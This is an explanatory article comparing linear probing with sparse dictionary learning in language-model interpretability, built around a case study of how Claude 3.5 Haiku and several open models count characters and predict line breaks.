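# Sparse dictionary learning for finding what a language model represents, and why starting with probes can fail

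## What a probe tests and what a sparse dictionary learns

Linear probing and sparse dictionary learning are two methods for finding out which properties of a text a language model represents in its internal numbers. In linear probing, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and tests whether a simple formula can recover it from those numbers. In sparse dictionary learning, an algorithm splits the numbers into parts that recur across a large body of text, without being told which properties to look for. People or other models then work out what each part represents.

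The order in which researchers use probes and sparse dictionaries can matter a good deal. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, places line breaks. The researchers first tried probes but made little progress, because the probes targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

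Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an integer. The model receives only this list, without letters or page layout. It uses the list to compute a score for every token that could come next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in terms that interpretability researchers now commonly use. The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The residual stream is this running sum at each token, and an activation is the vector that the model computes at one token and one layer. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small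 models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The layers are of two kinds, attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers consist of attention heads, which take information from the residual stream at one token and write it into the residual stream at a later one, so the activation at the end of a sentence can carry facts about the beginning. MLPs work on one token at a time. They contain many units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

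The coordinates of the residual stream can't be interpreted individually, even in principle, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every layer to match, and get a model with the same behavior and different coordinates. Neurons are better candidates, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but they often respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

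### Properties as directions

A direction is a more promising unit. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each property as a direction in activation space, and the length of the activation along that direction gives the property's strength. If several properties are present, their contributions add up. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

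A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and a high-dimensional space can hold many more of these. A property that is present then also registers faintly along the directions of others. This interference stays small if the properties are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at any one time.

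In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial properties of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the properties were rare, it stored more than two in overlapping directions. This shows that superposition can occur, but the paper says it is unclear how far the result applies to large language models. Finding mixed neurons in a large model would not settle the question, because Bricken and colleagues worked out a case in which a network with a single neuron and no superposition predicts better if the neuron responds to two unrelated inputs than to one.

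### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a labelled quantity from activations. The quantity is the target variable. For an activation *a*, the probe computes

*w · a + b*

where *w* is a direction, *b* is a constant, and the dot represents the dot product: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. For a quantity such as a length, this number is the prediction. For a yes-or-no property, a logistic function squashes it into a probability between 0 and 1.

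To train a probe, a researcher collects texts, labels each with the true value of the target variable, runs the language model on them and saves the activations. An optimizer then adjusts *w* and *b* until the predictions fit the labels, while the language model's weights stay fixed. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the usual method for a yes-or-no probe, minimizing the logistic loss plus a penalty on the squared length of *w*, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training texts. Researchers judge the probe by its accuracy on held-out texts, which were not used in training.

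Before any of this, the researcher has to make three choices.

Before training a probe, a researcher must choose which property to look for, and this is the one choice that no amount of computing can search over. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, lists this among its built-in limits. It limits the work to properties that have labelled data and that the researcher already believes are relevant.

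Researchers must also choose which tokens and layers to probe. A probe for a whole message needs one vector, but the model produces one per token. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried the average over tokens, the maximum, the last token alone and a weighted sum. They read a single layer per model and note that nobody knows the best layer beforehand. Researchers usually find it by trial and error. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first picked the five best layers using one standard probe, then compared every combination of probe type and token choice on those layers. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, it chose the average over tokens at layer 33.

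The last choice is the form of the probe. A single number or a yes-or-no question needs only one direction. A target with several categories needs one direction for each, so *w* becomes a matrix. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for instance, uses a nine-way probe to identify which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into the model's activations. A probe can also be nonlinear. The attention probe that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested learns one vector that sets how much weight each token gets and another that reads out the answer. Flexible probes can find information that a linear one misses, but they are also more prone to learning the task themselves, which is one of several reasons to be unsure what a high score shows.

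### Sparse autoencoders

In this field, a dictionary is a learned set of directions, a few of which combine to reconstruct each activation. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reproduce the activation it receives. Between its input and output, it represents the activation with a large number of units, only a few of which may be active. Each unit, called a feature, has a direction and a level of activity on each token.

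The first half of the network, the encoder, computes the strength of feature *i*:

*fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + cᵢ)*

The second half, the decoder, adds up the features' directions *d*, each weighted by its strength, together with a constant vector:

*â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a huge collection of activations:

*‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)*

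The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each active direction and is weighted by λ. Neither term uses labels. The formula assumes that each direction has length one, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

When a dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, many combinations of feature strengths can reconstruct the same activation. Only the sparsity requirement narrows them down. Bricken and colleagues note that more powerful algorithms exist for this problem, but they chose a simple autoencoder partly because a stronger method might recover structure that the language model itself cannot access.

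*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

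The sparsity penalty pushes every feature's strength toward zero, including those that ought to be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoid this with the TopK variant, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features on each token, setting the rest to zero. The researcher then picks the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ. The team trained such a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of the features were dead. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had missed some of the information GPT-4 uses.

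### A worked example with three directions

Three properties can share two dimensions if each is represented by a direction of length one, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. In coordinates, the directions are *d₁* = (1, 0), *d₂* = (−0.5, 0.87) and *d₃* = (−0.5, −0.87). They point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues give as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare properties.

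Suppose a text has only the second property, at strength 2. The activation is twice *d₂*, or (−1, 1.73). An encoder that uses the same three directions takes the activation's dot product with each and gets −1, 2 and −1. The two values of −1 are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative, which leaves (0, 2, 0). The decoder multiplies *d₂* by 2 and returns (−1, 1.73), a perfect reconstruction.

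The encoder is less accurate when properties occur together. If the first and second are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder finds the right two features but at half their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so the information about them is lost. This is why the method relies on sparsity, meaning that few properties are present at once.

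The example gives the encoder its directions, whereas a real dictionary has to learn them. If only one property occurs at a time, the activations from many texts lie along three rays that leave the origin at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A dictionary of three features can reconstruct all of these activations with one active feature each only if its directions run along those rays, which pushes training toward those directions. The penalty makes the recovered strength slightly too low. For the activation above, the loss is (2 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 2 − λ/2. A TopK encoder with *k* = 1 returns the true strength, 2.

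A linear probe could read the second property from the same activations. With *w* equal to *d₂*, it gives 2 when that property is present at strength 2 and −1 when either of the others is, so a threshold in between separates the cases. Gurnee and colleagues observe that the encoder of any feature is a linear probe with a ReLU-like step at the end. But a probe's direction comes from labels, so it finds *d₂* only if somebody has labelled the texts for the second property. If the labels had marked texts with *either* the first or the second property, the probe would have settled on a direction near 60 degrees, midway between the two. It would also have scored perfectly, so the researcher could not tell from the score that the label covered two separate properties.

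### Other kinds of dictionary

Two common relatives of the SAE are the transcoder and the crosscoder. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) uses transcoders to replace the original computation with a wider layer that has few active units. A crosscoder, introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), reads and reconstructs the activations of several layers at once, so one feature can represent a property across those layers instead of a new feature representing it at each layer.

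### Giving features names

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions, one for each feature. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers read activating examples, which are passages from a text corpus on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues drew theirs from the 20 texts that activated each feature most strongly. For one feature, these passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the feature easy to label.

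Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. A model receives texts on which the feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not, then names what the first group has in common. To check the label, a model marks which new texts contain the named concept, and the researcher measures how well those marks match the feature's activity.

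Such labels can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still scored high, because the scoring method mostly rewarded covering the cases where the feature was active and barely penalized including cases where it wasn't. They expect the problem to get worse with larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Natural text also makes it hard to tell apart properties that tend to occur together. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask that a description hold up on varied inputs, which may include synthetic text constructed so that chosen variables change independently.

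### Attribution graphs and patching

A feature's label describes what activates it. An attribution graph is one way to study how the feature affects the model's output, by showing how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the possible outputs and error terms for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Each edge gives the size of one node's direct effect on another. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behavior.

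In one of their prompts, the model has to name the sport Michael Jordan plays. In the graph, one path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that favor the names of sports in general. Another runs from the name to features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer and a smaller one on the other group, as we would expect if the two paths run in parallel. Such tests are necessary because the graph describes a stand-in for the model, and the stand-in may reach the same output in a different way. The graphs also show only what information attention heads moved, not why the heads attended to the tokens they did.

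Patching intervenes without a dictionary, by replacing part of an activation with a value from elsewhere to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the information is. Because both prompts are English statements about a location, the test isolates the landmark, whereas deleting an activation would disturb everything it carries.

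The result of patching depends on the direction of copying. If an output requires two components, copying one correct activation into a run on the wrong prompt doesn't restore the answer, because the other component is still wrong, but copying one wrong activation into a correct run breaks it. If either component alone is enough, the first copy restores the answer and the second doesn't break it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as separate tests, the first of whether an activation is sufficient for a behavior and the second of whether it is necessary. As with probing, the researcher must choose what to look for beforehand, in this case which difference between the prompts to trace.

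### What each method presupposes

A researcher has to name a concept before training a probe for it. The probe then uses the labels efficiently, because its direction is fitted only to that concept. Belinkov concludes that probes are mainly useful to people who already have expectations about which properties matter. Peng and colleagues describe concepts as the input to a probing experiment and the output of a dictionary.

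A sparse dictionary assumes that a model's activations are sums of parts, that each part has roughly one direction, and that only a few parts are present at a time. If the model represents something in a different way, training will still produce a set of features, because any accurate sparse reconstruction lowers the loss. Whoever names the features then has to notice that they do not correspond to separate things.

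## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku: why probing first failed

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines limited to a fixed number of characters, as is often the case in source code, old emails, scanned articles and court rulings. To predict such text well, a model has to predict the newline tokens that mark the line breaks.

A person can see when a line is about to run out of room, but a model receives each token as an integer, and nothing in the integer for "called" indicates that the word has six letters. The model has to learn the length of each token in training, then keep a running total of the characters in a line as it reads.

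### The aluminum prompt

Gurnee and colleagues built much of their study around a short passage about engineers choosing a chemical element. Its lines hold at most 50 characters, and its last, unfinished line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. The next word should be "aluminum", but " aluminum." needs 10 characters, counting the space and the period, so the correct prediction is a newline. In a second version, the atomic number is 50, so the model should write "tin", which fits on the same line.

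If the same unfinished line were in a document 80 characters wide, the character count would still be 42, but 38 characters would remain and "aluminum" would be correct. The count alone therefore doesn't determine whether the word fits. The model needs the number of characters remaining, which is the width minus the count, and has to compare it with the length of a word it has not yet written.

The model also has to infer the line width, because the passage never states it. Each finished line gives a lower bound, since its last word fit, and an upper bound, since the next word did not. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word would have taken it to 53, so the width is between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines this evidence from several lines. But when they rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted newlines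 in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### The first attempt

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching, without success. They had deliberately left their dictionary features aside to test how useful the features were. Looking back, they name three mistakes, one for each choice that anyone training a probe has to make: what to look for, where to look, and what form of probe to use.

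The researchers' first mistake came from not knowing to distinguish line width from character count. In a footnote, they mention one unsuitable probe target that combined the current position with the line width, but they give no formula for it. It might have been something like the fraction of the line already used, which seems a natural choice because the decision to break the line depends on how close the end is. For 42 characters out of 50, that fraction is 0.84. If the model keeps the 42 at one token and the 50 at another, however, it may not have computed anything like 0.84 at either of them.

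A probe for the wrong quantity can still score well. Suppose every training text has a line width of 50 characters. The characters remaining then always equal 50 minus the character count, so you can turn a probe for one into an equally accurate probe for the other by subtracting its output from 50. You can't tell from the score which of the two the model represents unless the texts vary in width. The team later used texts of different widths to tell similar features apart.

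The right target for a probe also depends on the layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters remaining in the line only after attention heads have compared the current character count with the line width. Probing for that quantity would therefore be reasonable in later layers but not in the first ones.

The team's second mistake was not expecting the model to represent line width only on newline tokens. The obvious activation to probe when explaining what the model predicts after "called" is the one at "called", because the model makes its prediction there. That activation carries the character count, but the width is on the newline that ended the previous line. A newline is a sensible place for the width because the number of characters since the previous newline is the length of the line that has just ended, and later tokens can retrieve it through attention. In an appendix,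 the team also describes a character-count feature that responds more in documents with long lines. At least a trace of the width therefore reaches ordinary tokens, so "only" is a little too strong.

The right layer is just as hard to guess. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the character count is already easy to read after layer 1. But when T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the measurement on seven models with public weights, the best layer ranged from layer 3 in a small Pythia model to layer 18 in Gemma-3-4B.

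The third mistake was to start with one-dimensional linear regression. This mistake is the least obvious of the three because such a probe works very well by the usual standard.

### A high score on a curved representation

A linear probe for character count, trained on the residual stream after layer 1, reaches an R² of 0.985. R² is the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this score would mean a typical error of about five characters. The team reported this result in the finished study, when they knew character count was worth testing, so they may not have seen it during the first attempt.

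Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's average activations for the 150 character counts lie on a twisting curve in about six dimensions. The activation doesn't move one step along a single direction with each character.

A curve as simple as a half circle can produce such a score. Place the counts from 1 to 150 at equal steps along a half circle of radius 1, so that a count at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The vertical coordinate rises and then falls again, so it doesn't help a linear probe predict the count. The best linear probe uses only the horizontal coordinate, which falls from 1 to −1 as the count grows, and it has an R² of 0.985. The exact match with the model's score is a coincidence, since the model's curve is more complicated, but we can't use a score this high to tell a straight line from a half circle.

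The probe also discards information because it doesn't use the vertical coordinate. Between counts 1 and 2, the vertical coordinate changes by about 0.02 and the horizontal one by only about 0.0002, so the probe misses almost all of the difference between these counts.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model. Their linear probe for character count reached an R² of 0.86 at layer 5. The average activations there form a helix. Two coordinates move in a circle as the count increases, and a third rises almost steadily, which helps explain why a linear probe does well on a curved representation. When the researchers removed the three dimensions containing the helix, the model's line breaks became much less accurate, whereas removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. The model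 therefore uses something in those three dimensions, but removing them all together doesn't show how much each one matters.

### Comparing count and width inside an attention head

The extra dimensions matter because of how the model compares the count with the width. To score an earlier token, an attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, multiplies the earlier token's activation by another to get a key, and takes the dot product of the two. The head attends more to tokens with higher scores. The current token's activation represents the character count and the newline's activation represents the line width, so a useful head would give the newline a high score when the count is slightly below the width.

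If the model represented each number along a single direction, the matrices could only scale and shift it. Apart from that scaling and shifting, the score would be the count times the width. For any given width, it would keep rising or keep falling as the count grows, without peaking near the end of the line.

In two dimensions the matrices can also rotate vectors. Suppose the model places each number on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. The dot product of a count and a width is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when they are equal. To detect the point where 8 characters remain, the head rotates every count forward by 16 degrees, so the dot product is highest when the width exceeds the count by 8.

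| Character count | Line width | Characters remaining | Score in one dimension (product) | Score in two dimensions (cosine after rotation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1.0 |
| 72 | 80 | 8 | 5,760 | 1.0 |
| 42 | 80 | 38 | 3,360 | 0.5 |

The product is higher in the third row than in the first, although the third row's line has far more room left. The rotated score is correct in all three cases, and the same rotation works for every width.

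This argument applies only to comparisons inside an attention score. If a head first copied the width to the current token, the next layer could subtract the count from it, even if each number lay along a straight line. So a curved representation suits the mechanism this model uses, but a model could break lines correctly without one.

Gurnee and colleagues give a second reason for the extra dimensions. To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a straight ray, the model would need very long vectors for the highest counts. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length between layers, which squeezes points on a ray together. On a curve, vectors of similar length can still point in clearly different directions.

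### What the attribution graph showed

The team then computed an attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, using a crosscoder with 10 million features. Several edges ran from features on the previous newline to features that raise the score of another newline. To find out why heads attended to the previous newline, the team broke the attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, one on the newline and one on the current token. The features that contributed most were one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, on the newline, and one for a character count of 35 to 50, on the current token.

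Finding this pair of features corrected the first two mistakes, because width and count had separate features and the width feature was active on the newline. Several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which was a clue to the third mistake. On the word "called", for instance, one feature covered counts from about 35 to 55 and another from about 45 to 65. The team began to suspect that these overlapping features were pieces of a continuous curve.

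Each token's starting vector encodes the token's length, and attention heads in the first layers turn these lengths into a character count. Near the start of a line, each of these heads attends to the previous newline. After a few tokens, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. Different heads switch at different points. Together, the heads estimate the count as roughly the number of tokens times four, the typical token length, corrected for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads across the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

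The model seems to compute the line width in much the same way, by counting the characters between consecutive newlines, though partly with different heads. Another group of heads, which the team calls boundary heads, then compares the current count with the width. Their output activates features for the number of characters remaining. These features respond as the end of the line approaches, regardless of the next word.

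Meanwhile, the model has predicted the next word, and a "say aluminum" feature is active. The two paths meet late in the model at the most influential feature in the graph, which is active when the next word would run past the end of the line. Its two largest inputs are the "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching line end. It raises the newline's score and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features lower the newline's score when the next word would just fit.

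The researchers then tested this account by changing the model's activations. At the last two tokens of the prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the change to the six dimensions of the counting curve. Deleting those dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline.

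Another test used the characters "@@", which mark the start of a changed passage in listings of edits to computer code. Some of the heads involved in counting attend to this marker as well as to newlines. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, those heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed. They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same place. Most lowered the newline's probability somewhat from its original 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols and separators, and many of these also drew the counting heads' attention away from its usual target. The researchers found this failure by studying the mechanism, and it would be hard to guess from the model's behavior alone.

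### Probes with the right targets

Once the researchers knew which quantities to test and where, they went back to probes. For character count, they replaced regression with a logistic classifier that gives a probability for each count from 1 to 150. After layer 1, its typical error was about five characters.

That is roughly the error implied by the regression's R² of 0.985, so the new probes were probably no more accurate than the regression. They were more useful because they gave the team a separate direction for each count, and these directions follow the curve. The team trained another 150 probes for line width. They could then multiply both sets by an attention head's matrices to find out what the head does with them.

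Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely each count's direction matched each width's direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, equal counts and widths matched best, but their similarity was only about 0.25. After the researchers applied a boundary head's matrices, the best similarity rose to nearly 1, and each width now best matched a count slightly below it. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. The boundary head therefore rotates one set of directions onto the other with an offset, much as in the two-dimensional example. Because the offset does not depend on the width, the head can detect the end of a line in a document of any width.

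The model needs several boundary heads with different offsets because one of them alone would give similar outputs for 5 and for 17 characters remaining. The researchers used another set of probes, for characters remaining, to show that each head is most sensitive over a different range. One distinguishes values well from 0 to 10 and again from 15 to 20, another from 10 to 20, and a third from 5 to 15. The sum of their outputs separates all the values from 0 to 20. The team had predicted after finding the first head that there must be others.

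Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a linear classifier can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a classifier derived from average activations achieved an AUC of 0.91, where 1 means that every place with a line break ranks above every place without one and 0.5 is chance. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's mistakes in predicting the next word.

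### Whether the features were necessary

Gurnee and colleagues write that this level of clarity "likely would not have been possible" without the unsupervised features. This is one team's judgement in hindsight. They do not report how long they spent on the first attempt or which probes they tried, and nobody continued with probes alone for comparison. We can't tell how much of the later progress came from the features and how much from extra time on the problem.

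A researcher can fix each of the three mistakes within ordinary probing by training separate probes for width and count, trying them on every kind of token, and using a classifier with one output per value. But one wrong choice can hide that the others were right. A well-designed classifier for line width will do badly if the researcher trains it on activations from the middle of a line, and the researcher can't tell from the poor score which choice to change. The team found the quantities and their locations together, from the pair of features in the attribution graph.

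Later work confirms that probes can read the character count once researchers know to look for it. On Llama-3.1-8B, T-Tech got an R² of 0.79 at layer 5, and Todd and colleagues got 0.86 at the same layer on a somewhat different range of counts. But both groups took the target from the Claude study. T-Tech also found counting features in sparse autoencoders by checking which features' average activity varied most with character position, so that search needed character-position labels too. Neither study tests whether researchers could have found these quantities by probing if they hadn't already known about them.

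The best evidence that one can manage without a dictionary comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026). The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. They then copied activations from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence into one that asked for a longer one. Copying them at the token right after the number made the model favor ending the sentence early. This effect disappeared after layer 18, so something in that layer had to be reading the length. The researchers then measured how much each of the layer's heads carried forward from that token. Only three heads stood out, and each was strongest at a different distance from the end of the sentence.

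The same heads also worked when the prompt never stated a length. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third would end. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted a shorter third string. So the model stores the target length at the closing marks, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku stores line width at newlines. Inside the heads, positions and target lengths lay on two similar curves, aligned so that each position best matched the target length equal to it.

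So patching can find both the location and the heads without a trained dictionary. This isn't a clean counterexample, though, because Gurnee and Ameisen had led the line-breaking study, and the team recognized an arrangement its members already knew. Their starting task also made it easier to know which quantity to trace, because the prompt stated the target length as a number.

Probing first has also worked on a closely related quantity. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how much of its answer a model still has to write. This target is easy to think of in advance, and a single linear layer was enough to read it. They note that such a result shows what a probe can decode, which may differ from what the model uses.

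This evidence makes it plausible that the features saved the team a long search, but not that the search would have failed without them. The features also took some work to understand. At first the team saw dozens that seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and could not tell what distinguished them until they tested them on synthetic text.

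## Line breaking again: telling similar features apart with synthetic text

Reading activating examples did not help Gurnee and colleagues tell their newline features apart. Features that respond to different quantities can be active on the same passages.

### Two features with the same activating examples

Suppose feature A is active when the character count is between 40 and 50, and feature B is active when 10 or fewer characters remain on the line. In text with a line width of 50, both are active on exactly the same tokens. In wider text they separate:

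| Line width | Counts at which A is active | Counts at which B is active |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 |
| 75 | 40 to 50 | 65 to 75 |
| 100 | 40 to 50 | 90 to 100 |

If most of the wrapped text in a corpus has lines of about 50 characters, the activating examples for both features will show words near the ends of lines. A reader would probably label both features "just before a line break". That label fits B, but it fits A only because that line width is common in the corpus. A few documents with wider lines might appear among the examples, but the reader would have to count characters to notice anything odd.

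Activating examples show which inputs occur when a feature is active. If two features are active on the same tokens throughout a corpus, their examples will match, however many of them one reads. To tell the features apart, a researcher has to vary the correlated quantities separately. Here that means changing the character count while the number of characters remaining stays the same, and the other way round. (A probe trained on text of a single width has the same weakness.)

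### Rewrapping prose at many widths

To vary these quantities, Gurnee's team took a diverse collection of prose, removed all the newlines and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that fit within a fixed width. They did this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5.

One of their examples is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. The second line, "fathers brought forth on this continent," has exactly 40 characters, so no room remains after the comma. If you rewrap the passage at 50, the same comma is character 24 of its line and 26 characters remain. At 60, it is character 15 and 45 remain. The words are the same each time, so a feature that is active at one width and inactive at another must depend on the layout.

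The team ran the model on the rewrapped text and averaged each feature's activity over all tokens with the same character count. Plotting these averages against the count gives a tuning curve. A feature unrelated to the count has a roughly flat curve, and feature A would have a bump between 40 and 50.

Even on this dataset, a tuning curve for a single variable can mislead. Suppose the dataset has the same number of lines at each width. Lines of 22 different widths reach a count of 42, and only two of those widths, 45 and 50, leave 10 or fewer characters, so feature B is active on about 9% of the tokens at that count. Only the widths 145 and 150 reach a count of 142, and B is active in both. B's curve rises from 9% to 100%, so it looks like a feature for high counts. Drawing a separate curve for each width avoids this problem, because A's bump stays at the same count while B's moves with the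 end of the line.

### The families of features

Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the character count, and two of them are active at most counts. The team found several other families in the same way:

| Family | What its features respond to | Quantities to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | Characters since the last newline | Count and line width |
| Line width | Length of the line that a newline has just ended | Line width |
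| Boundary detectors | Characters remaining, whatever the next word is | Count and line width |
| Break predictors | A next word too long for the space left | Characters remaining and word length |
| Break suppressors | A next word that just fits | Characters remaining and word length |
| Early line ends | Space left over on the line before | Line length and line width |

Boundary detectors, break predictors and break suppressors are all active near the ends of lines, so their activating examples look similar. To separate them, the team averaged each feature's activity for every combination of characters remaining in the line and next-word length, using the word that came next in the text in place of the model's prediction. The activity of break predictors and suppressors depended on both quantities, while next-word length made no difference to boundary detectors.

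The features for early line ends are the easiest to dismiss as generic newline features. They respond to how much space was left when the line broke, which helps predict the next word. If a line ends after 42 characters in text wrapped at 50, the next word and the space before it must take up more than 8 characters, or the word would have fit on that line. A short word like "tin" is therefore unlikely to start the next line. The researchers point out that nobody would see this from a quick look at the activating examples.

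Testing on several line widths also revealed differences between features in the same family. In one dictionary, three character-count features were all active at counts from about 20 to 45, but one responded at every line width, another mainly in text with long lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. On text of a single width, all three could have had the same tuning curve. This is an example of feature splitting, in which one dictionary has several specialized features where another might have one.

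The approach also works for tables. The team made 20 in Markdown, a plain-text format that separates cells with vertical bars, and measured features on the bars. Some features were specific to a row number and others to a column number, but a label such as "vertical bars in tables" would fit them all.

### Reproductions in open models

In 2026, T-Tech repeated parts of this work on models with public weights. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at a width of 150 and checked whether each model's top prediction contained a newline where a line should end. Gemma-2 models got 71% to 78% of these places right, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters got 61% to 68%. GPT-2 XL got 20%, while Pythia-410m, a much smaller model, got 64%. T-Tech attributes this gap to the models' training data, since size can't explain it.

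Unlike in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the character count in the seven open models that T-Tech probed is easiest to read in later layers. Even there, linear probes do less well than in Claude, with the best R² ranging from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B. The open models also seem to use fewer dimensions. In six of the seven, three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variance in the average activations, while Claude needed six for 95%. But the Claude team averaged over many line widths and T-Tech used only one, so the text may explain some of this difference.

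Some of T-Tech's counting features have hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near a count of 62, and one in Gemma-2-9B peaks near 69. In each of the three models whose dictionaries T-Tech examined, the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features covered almost the whole line.

Many of these features already had labels on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes dictionaries for open models, along with feature descriptions written by language models. T-Tech found that the labels often missed the features' role in counting, even when they sounded plausible. We would expect this if the labels come from activating examples, because the words in those examples are easier to see than the character counts.

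Using a single width also leaves some of T-Tech's own features ambiguous. In 150-character text, a feature that peaks at a count of 62 could instead respond to 88 characters remaining, though this is unlikely because the exact distance to a line end so far away is of little use to a model. For features that peak close to 150, the data don't show whether they respond to the count or to the characters remaining, which is also the problem with features A and B.

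Todd and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on line widths up to 300. Its line breaks missed the correct place by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when the text contained only one to three earlier line breaks. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gets the break right by the third line, although it was tested only on widths up to 150.

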